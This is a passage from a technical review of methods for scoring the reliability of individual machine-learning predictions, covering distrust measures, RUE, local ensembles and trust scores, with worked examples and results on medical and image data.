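In *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024) measure distrust instead of trust, without using the model. They compute the probability that the input is an outlier and the probability that it lies in an uncertain region, where the neighbours' answers disagree.

The outlier probability is based on the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example. The method finds the share of training examples whose distance to their own k-th nearest neighbour is no larger, then compares that share with an estimate of how common outliers are. In the paper's example, k is 2 and an expert estimates that 20% of the training examples are outliers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The cut-off for outliers therefore follows a bell curve centred on 80%. The new input's distance exceeds that of 90% of the training examples,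 which is one standard deviation above the centre, so the probability that it is an outlier is 0.84.

For a two-class problem, the probability of uncertainty is the entropy of the neighbours' labels, which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. It is already 0.65 when five of six neighbours agree. For regression, Shahbazi and Asudeh use the spread of the neighbours' answers and rank it against the spread around each training example.

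They combine the outlier probability P_o and the uncertainty probability P_u in two ways:

strong distrust = P_o × P_u

weak distrust = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

Strong distrust is high only if both the outlier probability and the uncertainty are high, and weak distrust is high if either is. An input with an outlier probability of 0.84 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a strong distrust of 0.08 and a weak distrust of 0.86.

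The product in the Henriques score behaves like weak distrust, although it resembles the formula for strong distrust. One minus the weak distrust equals (1 − P_o) × (1 − P_u), a product of two measures of trust, so a single low factor makes it low. Strong distrust multiplies two measures of distrust, so it can be low even when one of them is high. Weak distrust corresponds to the density and local-fit criteria because each criterion states a necessary condition. Shahbazi and Asudeh intend strong distrust as a red flag for the worst cases. In their illustration, a classifier gets an isolated point wrong, but the point's strong distrust is low because its nearest neighbours all have the same label.

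Neither measure uses the model, so neither can detect a prediction that contradicts all the evidence around an input. If every neighbour is healthy and the model predicts a tumour, the entropy is still 0 because the neighbours all agree. In the Henriques score, the label agreement would be 0, which would make the whole score 0. Shahbazi and Asudeh consider it an advantage that their measures don't depend on the model, since the measures describe what a data set is fit for. They recommend using them alongside methods that examine the model.

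They also offer a way to choose k without labelled errors to tune it on. For each candidate k, they treat the training examples farthest from their k-th neighbour as outliers, and they keep the k that separates these most clearly from the next most distant examples. This sharpens the density measure, but the same k may not be good for judging the labels.

### A comparison on hospital records

Correia and colleagues compared five scores on the Indonesian records. They trained a logistic regression on 3,970 patients and tested it on another 442, for whom it was right 73% of the time. They repeated the procedure with new random splits, for ten runs in all. They deliberately kept the model simple, and it made enough mistakes to test whether the scores could detect them.

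All five scores run from 0 to 1, and those that need a radius or a number of neighbours use 0.107 and nine:

- Two scores come from clustering. DBSCAN groups points that have enough others close by and marks the rest as noise, and subtractive clustering builds groups around the points with the densest surroundings. In both cases the score is the size of the new patient's cluster divided by nine, with a maximum of 1, and a patient outside every cluster gets 0.
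- The distance score counts the neighbours within the radius that have the predicted label, and divides by nine, again with a maximum of 1.
- The interpretable confidence measure, adapted from van der Waa and colleagues, compares how close the neighbours with the predicted label are with how close the others are.
- The combined score is the one from Henriques and colleagues.

The model predicted outpatient care for about 330 of the 442 patients in each run, and about 30% of these predictions were wrong. A useful score should have a much lower error rate in its highest band. For the outpatient predictions, the averages over the ten runs were:

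| Score | Errors at 0 to 0.1 | Cases | Errors above 0.9 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive clustering | 30% | 298.8 | 24% | 24.8 |
| DBSCAN | 28% | 214.3 | 26% | 63.0 |
| Distance | 33% | 55.5 | 21% | 127.0 |
| Interpretable confidence | 36% | 211.6 | – | 0 |
| Combined | 39% | 65.0 | 8% | 24.7 |

The clustering scores hardly separated good predictions from bad ones. In one run, DBSCAN marked 2,136 of the 3,970 training patients as noise, so most new patients fell outside every cluster and scored 0. The clusters it found mixed the two classes. The largest had 202 outpatients and 31 inpatients, and one of the smaller ones had 15 and 17. Any cluster with at least nine members gives the full score, however mixed it is, because the calculation uses neither the labels nor the model's errors. Blood values also vary continuously from patient to patient, so there may be no natural groups.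 Sousa (2025) reports a similar result in *Reliability of machine learning models based on data density principles*, where a third clustering method failed on both synthetic body-mass data and records of coronary patients.

The distance score counts the neighbours that have the predicted label but not those that have a different one. A patient with 40 neighbours, nine of whom have the predicted label, gets a score of 1. For the same patient, the combined score would multiply full density by a label agreement of 0.23. This difference helps explain why 21% of the 127 outpatient predictions in the distance score's highest band were wrong.

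### Why the interpretable confidence measure stayed below one half

Almost no prediction scored above 0.5 on the interpretable confidence measure. Correia and colleagues put this down to strict criteria, and the formula shows where the strictness comes from. Each of the k nearest neighbours, at distance d_i, gets the weight

w_i = exp(−(d_i² / σ)²)

where σ is the average of the squared distances. The score is the average weight of the neighbours with the predicted label minus the average weight of the others, and negative results become 0.

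If nine neighbours are all at the same distance and all have the predicted label, each d_i² equals σ, so every weight and the score itself are exp(−1) = 0.37. Even perfect agreement therefore gives a score of around 0.4. If one of the nine has the other label, the two averages are both 0.37 and the score is 0, because an average over one neighbour counts as much as an average over eight. Most neighbourhoods contain some disagreement, which accounts for the 212 outpatient predictions in the lowest band. When Correia and colleagues divided the difference between the two averages by their sum, the scores spread over the whole range.

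Even with that correction, the measure doesn't test density. If every distance becomes ten times larger, σ becomes a hundred times larger and the weights don't change. An input far from all the training data can therefore have one of the highest scores if its nearest neighbours agree.

### How much better was the combined score?

Correia and colleagues concluded that the combined score was the best of the five, because its error rate fell most consistently and its predictions were spread over all the bands:

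| Combined score | Errors, outpatient predictions | Cases | Errors, inpatient predictions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 39% | 65.0 | 49% | 40.3 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 42% | 36.6 | 23% | 21.4 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 38% | 25.5 | 20% | 15.5 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 40% | 21.4 | 12% | 12.0 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 40% | 17.2 | 7% | 8.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 25% | 22.0 | 8% | 5.3 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 26% | 30.6 | 9% | 3.5 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 21% | 44.1 | 2% | 2.9 |
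| 0.8–0.9 | 16% | 43.3 | 0% | 1.1 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 8% | 24.7 | 0% | 1.2 |

The score is clearly related to errors, but it isn't a probability of being right. For scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the model was wrong in 40% of its outpatient predictions and only 7% of its inpatient predictions. A hospital that used one cut-off for both would reject many correct inpatient predictions. The zeros at the bottom right are based on about two patients per run.

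Comparing the highest bands exaggerates the combined score's advantage, because its highest band contains only 25 outpatient predictions, while the distance score's contains 127. Among the 127 outpatient predictions with the highest combined scores, about 17% are wrong (estimated from the averages in the table), compared with 21% for the distance score, a difference of about five patients.

The combined score has almost no lead over the interpretable confidence measure. About 17% of the 119 outpatient predictions that each score ranked highest were wrong. The combined score is easier to read because it uses the range from 0 to 1 better. But a user who can choose a cut-off cares about the order of the predictions, and the two scores ordered the outpatient predictions about equally well on these familiar inputs.

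The model's own probability is a more important baseline because it needs no extra computation. In its highest band, Correia and colleagues found error rates of about 20% for outpatient predictions and 33% for inpatient predictions. The combined score's rates were much lower, at 8% and 0%, but the figures for the probability come from a single run. Relatively few predictions reached the highest bands, so the 33% could be one mistake among three. A convincing comparison would count each method's mistakes over all ten runs, with both methods accepting the same number of predictions.

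The combined score may also have benefited from the model's weakness. Label agreement is in effect a second classifier that predicts the most common label among the neighbours. A logistic regression on these features can only separate the classes with a flat boundary, so the neighbours' labels can contain information that the model did not capture. A more flexible model might already have captured that information, in which case the neighbours' labels would add less.

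### Results on other data

Testing one model on ten random splits of one data set can't settle which score is best. Correia repeated the comparison on 1,363 coronary patients from a hospital in Coimbra, Portugal, using a logistic regression that predicted death with 76% accuracy. The radius was 0.089 and the target number of neighbours was again nine. The combined score again did best. On average, 39 of about 109 predictions of survival scored above 0.8, and few of those were wrong.

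The result was much less useful for predictions of death. Correia reports that the errors fell to zero in the highest bands, but no prediction of death scored above 0.8 in any of the ten runs. About 19 of the 28 predictions of death in each test set scored 0.1 or less. Only about 30% of the patients had died, so a patient predicted to die will often have few neighbours, or neighbours who mostly survived. A doctor who relied on this score would trust the model almost only when it predicts survival.

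In a third test, Correia trained tree-based models to predict the number of daily hospital admissions for respiratory illness in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, using four years of data, and tested the reliability scores on the fifth year. A prediction counted as correct if it was within eight admissions of the true figure. The combined score, adapted to use the same tolerance, did not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, and in one band above 0.6 every prediction was wrong. CONFINE did no better, with more errors in its highest band than in its lowest. This may be partly because it used the model's residuals on its own training days, which a tree-based model can fit much more closely than new days. CONFIVE multiplied by a density term worked better, and its highest band had the fewest errors.

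Even that score was high for some bad predictions. One was for a Monday in late July with 92 admissions. Its seven nearest neighbours were Mondays in June or July with similar weather, and they had between 47 and 64 admissions. The high score was correct given the data, because the neighbours were close and their admission counts were fairly consistent. The cause of the extra admissions was not among the recorded features, so changing the radius or the number of neighbours would not have revealed it.

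## How can the model's own gradients define similarity?

The distances in the last section depend only on the features, so they are the same for every model, but the similarities a model has learned can be quite different. In *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) studied a neural network that sorts simulated quantum states into two phases, one uniform and one with an alternating pattern. The network treated all the uniform states as nearly identical, whatever interaction strength produced them. It also separated states that a physicist would call the same. Reversing the sign of every number that describes a state makes no physical difference, and the network classified both versions accurately, but the training states with the most influence on a prediction always had the same sign as the new state.

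Schulam and Saria base their similarity measure on the model's gradients. The gradient g(x) lists how much the model's output at x changes when each parameter (such as a network weight) changes slightly. Two inputs are similar if a parameter adjustment that changes the output at one also changes the output at the other. Their algorithm, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), uses these gradients to estimate how much a prediction would change if the model were trained on different data.

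### The bootstrap without the refitting

The classical way to estimate this is the bootstrap. From n training examples, one draws n at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. One then refits the model from scratch on this sample and repeats the process many times. If the refitted models disagree about an input, the prediction there depends heavily on which examples were in the data. But a hundred refits take about a hundred times as much computation as the original training, and they require access to the training procedure.

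RUE replaces each refit with a single step from the fitted parameters θ̂. At the minimum of the training loss, the pulls of the individual examples on the parameters cancel out. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, ∇ℓ_i its gradient with respect to the parameters, and w_i the number of times the example appears in the new sample. Changing the counts from 1 to w_i upsets the balance. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, describes how quickly the pull changes as the parameters move, so the step that approximately restores the balance is

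θ* ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹ Σ_i (w_i − 1) ∇ℓ_i

For example, a one-parameter model, f(x) = θx, might have three training inputs, 1, 2 and 3, with residuals of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The loss is half the squared error, so H = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. If the new sample leaves out the first example, keeps the second and includes the third twice, the sum in the formula is −0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.4, and θ rises by 0.4/14 = 0.029. A full refit would raise it by only 0.018, because the new sample's Hessian is 22 and the formula still uses 14. In a large data set, the two Hessians would usually be much closer.

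The eigenvalues of H measure the curvature of the loss along perpendicular directions in parameter space. For a neural network, most of them are near zero and some are negative, so H may have no usable inverse. Schulam and Saria add a constant λ to every eigenvalue, a step they call damping, and choose λ so that the smallest eigenvalue becomes at least 1.

### The score as a sum over training examples

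The step leads to a formula for the variance of the prediction:

- The output at x changes by about g(x)ᵀ(θ* − θ̂).
- For squared error, the chain rule gives ∇ℓ_i = r_i g(x_i), where r_i is the residual on example i.
- The change in output is therefore −Σ_i (w_i − 1) r_i a_i, with a_i = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x_i).
- Each count w_i has an average of 1 and a variance close to 1, and the counts are almost independent of each other.

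The variance of the sum is then approximately the sum of the variances:

σ²_RUE(x) ≈ Σ_i r_i² k(x, x_i), where k(x, x_i) = [g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x_i)]²

Schulam and Saria prove this for a wider family of losses. For a yes-or-no classifier, r_i is the predicted probability minus the label (1 or 0), and g is the gradient of the log-odds.

The counts in the last step of the derivation are slightly correlated, because they always add up to n. The exact variance of the linearised prediction is therefore lower than the sum by (Σ r_i a_i)²/n. This correction is zero if the gradients of the training losses add up to zero, as they do at a minimum without a penalty. Otherwise it can be as large as the sum, however many examples there are. *Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026), a method closely related to RUE, therefore subtracts the average gradient when training has stopped early or included a penalty.

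The kernel also removes the last section's problem of choosing units. In a linear model, recording age in days instead of years multiplies the age entry of every gradient by 365 and the curvature for age by 365². These factors cancel in g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x_i), apart from the effect of damping.

### How the two criteria enter the formula

Schulam and Saria interpret the sum as a measure of local fit. If k measures similarity, the score is high when the model has large errors on training examples similar to x. They relate density to the Hessian. Where the training data determine the parameters strongly, the curvature is high, so H⁻¹ and the score are small. They say the link to density holds "if we consider curvature to be a proxy for density".

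For example, copying the data set ten times makes H ten times larger, so each kernel value falls to a hundredth, while the number of terms rises tenfold. The variance therefore falls to a tenth, as it should with ten times as much evidence.

The Laplace approximation, an older Bayesian method, uses the same ingredients without the residuals. It treats the parameters as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution around θ̂ and a covariance of H⁻¹, which gives the prediction a variance of

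σ²_Laplace(x) = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

No r_i appears here, so a region where the model fits badly gets the same score as one where it fits well. Schulam and Saria conclude that Laplace reflects density but not local fit.

RUE's covariance for the parameters is H⁻¹ (Σ r_i² g(x_i) g(x_i)ᵀ) H⁻¹, a sandwich estimator. When the model has the right form and the noise variance is the same everywhere, the middle factor is close to H times that variance, and the sandwich reduces to the Laplace covariance, provided Laplace includes the noise variance. RUE therefore gives different information only when the size of the errors varies or the model has the wrong form, which are the cases the local-fit criterion is for.

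Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, offer a way to separate the two influences. The RUE variance is the product of two factors:

σ²_RUE(x) ≈ [Σ k(x, x_i)] × [Σ r_i² k(x, x_i) / Σ k(x, x_i)]

The second factor is a weighted average of squared residuals, so it measures local fit. The first contains only gradients and the Hessian, and it is the only factor that represents the density criterion.

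Even when both factors are accurate, they estimate how much the prediction would change with new data, not how wrong it is. A straight line fitted to a million points on a curve would hardly change if it were refitted to a new sample of points, but it would still be far from the curve in places.

### A check with three training examples

A linear model with two features can test this reading of the formula. The figures below are a worked check, not published experimental results. The model is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so g(x) = x. The training inputs are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), with residuals of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. The loss gradients sum to zero, so the formula needs no correction. The undamped Hessian has 14 and 0 on its diagonal, and a damping of 1 makes these 15 and 1.

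| New input | RUE variance | Laplace variance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), among the training inputs | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| (20, 0), far beyond them | 0.25 | 26.7 |
| (0, 5), in a direction absent from training | 0 | 25 |

RUE correctly gives (20, 0) a higher variance than (2, 0), but for a reason that conflicts with the idea of similarity. The kernel between the training example at (2, 0) and an identical input is 0.07, while its kernel with (20, 0) is 7.1. The kernel grows with distance because it depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction.

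This model doesn't weight the residuals locally either. For a new input at (1, 0), 64% of the weight falls on the residual at (3, 0) and only 7% on the residual at (1, 0). A linear model has a single parameter for the whole axis, so errors anywhere along it affect every prediction, and errors farthest from the origin have the largest effect.

How local the weighting is depends on the model. In a radial basis function network like the one in the validity index design, the gradients with respect to the output weights are the unit activations. If each example fully activates one unit and no others, the RUE variance in unit h's region is s_h²/n_h, where s_h² is the average squared error there and n_h is the number of examples. Kramer and colleagues base the narrower of their confidence limits on this quantity.

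At (0, 5), every kernel value is zero. If the kernel measures similarity, no training example resembles the new input, and the density criterion should reject the prediction. But RUE's sum is also zero, which is its best possible score. The training data never change θ₂, so it keeps its starting value in every resampled model, and the models all make the same prediction at (0, 5). If θ₂ is 0 and the true effect of the second feature is 4 per unit, that prediction is wrong by 20.

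Full bootstrap refits from the same starting values would agree just as closely, so the single-step shortcut isn't the cause. Resampling the examples cannot create one with a non-zero second feature. Refits from different random starting values would disagree and so reveal the problem.

Laplace does flag (0, 5), but its variance there is 25/λ, which depends only on the damping λ. With λ = 0.01, it would be 2,500. RUE also becomes sensitive to damping when the training inputs have almost no component in some direction. If the second training input were (2, 0.01), with the same residuals, the RUE variance at (0, 5) would be below 0.0001 with a damping of 1 and above 300 with a damping of 0.0001.

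In a real network, an input's gradient rarely lies entirely in directions absent from training, so a score of exactly zero is unlikely. But the score can still be too low if much of the gradient lies in those directions. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee higher uncertainty away from the training data. They tune its overall scale on validation data, but rescaling leaves a score of zero unchanged.

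### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) addressed this weakness in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*. They argue that RUE and Laplace both work poorly when the training data leave a prediction underdetermined, so that many models fit the data equally well but disagree about the new input. The Hessian then has eigenvalues near zero. Other methods add damping to limit the effect of these eigenvalues, but Madras and colleagues use them to detect underdetermined predictions.

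Their method finds the m directions with the highest curvature, removes them from the new input's gradient, and measures the length of what remains:

E_m(x) = ‖U_mᵀ g(x)‖

where the columns of U_m are the remaining, flat directions. Moving the parameters along these directions barely changes the training loss, so it produces a "local ensemble" of models that fit about equally well. The score is proportional to the standard deviation of their predictions.

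In the example above, with m = 1, the score is 5 at (0, 5), so the method flags the input that RUE misses. But the score is 0 at (20, 0), because the data determine θ₁ well. If the true relation stops being linear beyond 3, the prediction at (20, 0) may be badly wrong without any warning. The method also doesn't use the residuals, so it doesn't test local fit.

Madras and colleagues first checked the score against ensembles of 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds. On four tabular data sets, the score's correlation with the spread of the ensemble's predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. They then added features that were linear combinations of existing ones, and at test time drew the new features independently. This produced new combinations of ordinary values, as with the six-year-old who weighs 90 kg. Local ensembles detected these inputs better than three nearest-neighbour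 methods, including two that measured distance between the network's internal representations.

A test on photographs of celebrities gave mixed results. In the training images, an irrelevant attribute, such as wearing glasses, always matched the label. In the test images it matched only half the time, and the networks misclassified at least 90% of the images where it didn't match. The task was to detect these unfamiliar images. The test measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image from the unfamiliar group gets a higher score than one from the familiar group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

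| Label and misleading attribute | Local ensemble, loss gradient | Local ensemble, output gradient | Network's top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Male, hat | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Attractive, glasses | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Each version did better than the other on one of the two labels, and a user who doesn't know which inputs are unfamiliar cannot tell in advance which version to choose. For the "attractive" label, neither version did much better than chance.

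The number m also has to be chosen. If it is too low, the score includes directions that the data determine well, and if it is too high, the score misses some flat directions. *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits* (2025) applied the score to models that run on quantum computers. It found that the score worked reliably on two families of functions, but that a suitable m is easy to identify only when a clear gap separates large and small eigenvalues.

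### What the first experiments found

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard regression data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test data 20 times. Every model was a network with one layer of 50 hidden units. They trained it on 90% of the examples in the four smaller sets and, to imitate a shortage of data, on only about 600 examples in the others. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded a tolerance, which they varied over most of the range of observed errors.

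They compared RUE with the Laplace approximation, a kernel density estimate on the raw features, and a bootstrap that needs less computation because it takes one ordinary gradient step without using the Hessian. RUE had the highest AUC for most data sets and tolerances. Since the Laplace approximation and the density estimate don't use the model's errors, this is some evidence that the residuals help. On the energy data, RUE separated right from wrong predictions well at every tolerance. On the power-plant data, no method reached an AUC of 0.56, so none was very useful. As in the tests of CONFINE, the test inputs came from the same data sets as the training inputs, so the experiment hardly tested the density criterion.

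Schulam and Saria also turned each score into a bell curve around the prediction, with the estimated noise added to the variance, and measured how much probability the curve gave to the true answer. The measure is the negative log likelihood, for which lower is better:

| Data set | RUE | Laplace | One-step bootstrap | Deep ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.55 | 2.39 |
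| Energy | 2.27 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.40 |
| Power | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.90 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.01 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starts. Their advantage of 0.15 on housing means they gave the true answers about 16% more probability density on average than RUE did, and on yacht they gave about six times as much. Schulam and Saria took the ensemble figures from an earlier paper, so the gap includes differences in the networks' predictions as well as in the uncertainty estimates. They also fixed the training settings for all data sets and suspected that tuning would have improved RUE's results.

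RUE did only slightly better than the one-step bootstrap on this measure, although the Hessian accounts for most of RUE's computation. Laplace was much worse throughout, perhaps because damping gives every flat direction a substantial variance and a network has many of them.

In a small test of inputs beyond the training range, Gibson and colleagues trained networks on a noisy sine curve between −π and π and tested them between 4 and 6. Their method replaces RUE's whole-number counts with continuous random weights. Its 90% bands contained the true curve at 90% of the points inside the training range and 86% of those outside, compared with 74% and 61% for actual bootstrap refits. An approximation to refitting would not normally outperform refitting itself, so much of the advantage probably comes from tuning the width of the bands. With a single feature, an input can lie beyond the data but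 can't combine features in a new way, so this test is closer to (20, 0) than to (0, 5).

### Memory and time

For a model with d parameters and n training examples, RUE as first published stores d² numbers for the Hessian and n × d for the gradients, and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of d³ operations. Schulam and Saria's networks were small enough for this. With 13 input features, a network with 50 hidden units has 751 parameters, and its Hessian takes about 4.5 megabytes. For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian would take 400 terabytes, and the gradients of 50,000 training examples another 2 terabytes.

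Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix. Schulam and Saria suggested using this to approximate the inverse but did not test it, and it requires a lengthy calculation for each new input. Local ensembles compute the m directions once and reuse them, but must keep them all in memory. Madras and colleagues used 3,000 directions for the photographs and report that memory limited their choice of m. Storing that many directions for a model with 10 million parameters would take 120 gigabytes.

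Later methods replace the Hessian with a compressed substitute that they compute once. In *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021) use a low-rank approximation of the Fisher information matrix, which identifies the directions in parameter space that most affect predictions on the training data. They report that their method detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as or better than existing methods, with less computation. *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) expresses a family of scores as a covariance matrix multiplied on both sides by a gradient, and reuses one stored inverse for any quantity derived from the model's parameters.

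Nodet and George use a factored approximation that handles each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the full matrix would have a trillion entries. The approximation builds that block from two matrices with a million entries each, plus a set of corrected eigenvalues. Nodet and George say the effect of such approximations on the scores still needs study.

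*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) drops the matrix and uses only the size of the gradient. This score recovered the correct pattern of uncertainty on three toy classification problems. But without the matrix, it doesn't account for where the training data lie. In the linear example, the score would be the same for (5, 0) and (0, 5), although the training data cover only one of those directions.

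### When the training errors vanish

If a network fits its training data exactly, every term in the RUE sum is zero, so the reported uncertainty is zero at every input. The density factor can't change this because the formula multiplies it by the residuals.

Nodet and George replace each residual r_i with the left-out error from the discussion of the validity index network, r_i / (1 − h_i), where the leverage h_i is now g(x_i)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x_i). For a neural network, this formula only approximates the left-out error. It also doesn't help when a residual is exactly zero and damping added after training keeps the leverage below 1, because the estimated error is then zero too. The damping should therefore match the penalty used in training, and Nodet and George found that a value close to that penalty worked well on small data sets.

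They tested whether the corrected score can distinguish noisy data from missing data. They divided images of handwritten digits, and separately of clothing, into two broad classes. In each case they gave random labels to one original category, such as trousers, and removed another, such as bags, from the training data. They compared the corrected score with a version that assumes equal noise everywhere and so depends only on gradients. The table gives the AUC for picking out test images from each altered category, averaged over five runs:

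| Images | Altered category | Corrected score | Equal-noise score | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random labels | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Digits | Removed | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Clothing | Random labels | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Clothing | Removed | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The ratio measures almost only local fit, and it identified the noisy category nearly perfectly. It also predicted which mistakes the network would correct after retraining on clean labels, with an AUC of 0.91 for digits and 0.94 for clothing. Missing categories were harder to detect, and the results for clothing varied widely between runs. One possible explanation, based on the formulas, is that neither score captures the part of a gradient that lies in directions absent from training. The equal-noise score is also a sum of kernel values, so it would again be zero at (0, 5).

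On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Nodet and George used the scores to find misclassified test images. For a convolutional network, the AUC was 0.86 for the corrected score, 0.85 for the equal-noise score and 0.88 for an ensemble of ten networks. For a vision transformer, it was 0.75 for both scores and 0.80 for the ensemble. The scores took minutes to compute, while the transformer ensemble took hours to train. With gradients from only the convolutional network's last layer, the AUC fell to 0.67 for the equal-noise score but only to 0.82 for the corrected score, so the residuals mattered most when the gradients contained the least information.

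## How is similarity measured inside deep networks and language models?

The gradient of a large network has an entry for every parameter, so storing and comparing gradients takes a lot of memory and computation. A representation is the list of numbers that an inner layer computes from an input. It is much shorter, often a few hundred numbers long. Most reliability scores for deep networks therefore use representations to find an input's neighbours.

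### Why not compare pixels or words?

Comparing the raw inputs would take even less computation, but it works badly for images and text. If a 10 × 10 image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1), moving the stripes one pixel to the side reverses every pixel. The straight-line distance between the two images is then 10, the largest possible, while a plain grey square (0.5) is only 5 away from either. "The scan shows a tumour" and "The scan shows no tumour" have opposite meanings but differ by one word, while "Imaging revealed a malignant growth" is similar in meaning to the first sentence but shares only the word "a" with it.

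Raw inputs also have many dimensions, and distances between inputs tend to become more similar as dimensions are added. If each input is two random numbers between 0 and 1, the distance between two inputs varies by about half its average from pair to pair. A small colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If these were independent and random, almost any two photographs would be about 22.6 apart, varying by about 1%, and the nearest neighbour would be hardly nearer than any other photograph. Real photographs have much more structure, so the effect is weaker.

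Each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before it, and training shapes these transformations to help separate the classes. By the last hidden layer, a flat boundary can usually separate them, and two pictures of the same kind of object tend to be close even if their pixels differ. Distance in this layer reflects the features the network has learned to treat as relevant, which may be the wrong ones.

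### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that works with raw features or representations. It first removes outliers from each class by discarding the training examples that are farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class. Cross-validation determines the share to discard. The score for a new input is then

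trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

where the distance to a class is the distance to its nearest remaining example. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one. Suppose a classifier predicts a tumour:

| Situation | Distance to nearest tumour example | Distance to nearest healthy example | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
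| Prediction agrees with the nearest example | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Prediction contradicts it | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| As in the first row, but ten times as far from both | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| As in the first row, with a mislabelled "healthy" scan close by | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row shows why the outliers have to be removed. The mislabelled scan is far from the other healthy examples, so the first step would probably discard it and restore the score to 1.5.

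The third row shows that the score, like the interpretable confidence measure, doesn't test the density around the new input. The method uses density only to clean the training data. A moderately unfamiliar input can therefore score well. At extreme distances the score approaches 1, because the input's distances to the two examples can't differ by more than the distance between those examples. If the examples are 10 apart and the input is 1,000 away, the score is at most 1.01.

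Jiang and colleagues' score doesn't test local fit in the strict sense, because it uses the neighbours' labels but not the model's errors on them. They prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a sufficiently high score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. But where the labels are noisy, the best possible classifier is often wrong, so they don't claim that the score predicts every kind of mistake.

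The trust score identified right and wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did on five standard tabular data sets, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. On images its advantage was small or absent, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, as essentially negative. They computed the score from several layers of the network and found little difference.

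### What later tests of the trust score found

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) compared the trust score with the network's top probability on six combinations of data and network. The AUC here is the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one:

| Data and network | Top probability | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.971 | 0.975 |
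| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| House numbers, convolutional | 0.932 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional | 0.857 | 0.842 |
| Road scenes, pixel by pixel | 0.844 | 0.683 |

The trust score was ahead only for the simplest network. The comparison in the last row is somewhat unfair to it, because every training pixel is a potential neighbour but the search was feasible only with a small random sample of them. The CIFAR-100 result, however, held in repeated training runs. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the trust score was 1.4 percentage points behind in these runs, and that each method's results varied by only about 0.15 points.

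*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* suggests that distances become less meaningful in high dimensions. Another likely reason is that neighbours add little information when the network is good, because its final layer already separates the classes using the same representation in which the trust score measures distance. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that the score's advantage on a dataset of digits shrank as they trained the network to higher accuracy.

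Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six medical image data sets that ranged from 780 breast ultrasound scans to tens of thousands of retina photographs. None of the more elaborate methods was consistently better than the top probability at detecting mistakes on familiar kinds of image. These methods included the trust score, the Laplace approximation, deep ensembles and a network that measures distance to the centre of each class. Bernhardt and colleagues explain that a badly calibrated probability can still detect mistakes well because detection depends only on the order of the scores, and a network that is overconfident about everything can still rank its predictions well.

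One response is to combine the neighbours with the classifier's output instead of replacing it. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) does this with a learned score. In an example with logistic regression on credit-card defaults, the method generally lowered confidence in misclassified cases, and did so most where the neighbours were close. This is sensible because close neighbours that contradict a prediction are stronger evidence against it than distant ones.

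The trust score is still in use where data are scarce. Pachetti, Del Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Conditional Learning*, adapted it to a classifier of equipment for resuscitating newborns, trained on 87 photographs. They inverted the ratio because the original has no upper limit and is hard to interpret. Their classifier always chooses the class with the nearest centre, so the inverted ratio lies between 0 (an exact match) and 1 (halfway between two classes). A score computed from the same distances as the prediction can never show that another class is closer, so they computed their final score in a simplified space with at most 40 dimensions.

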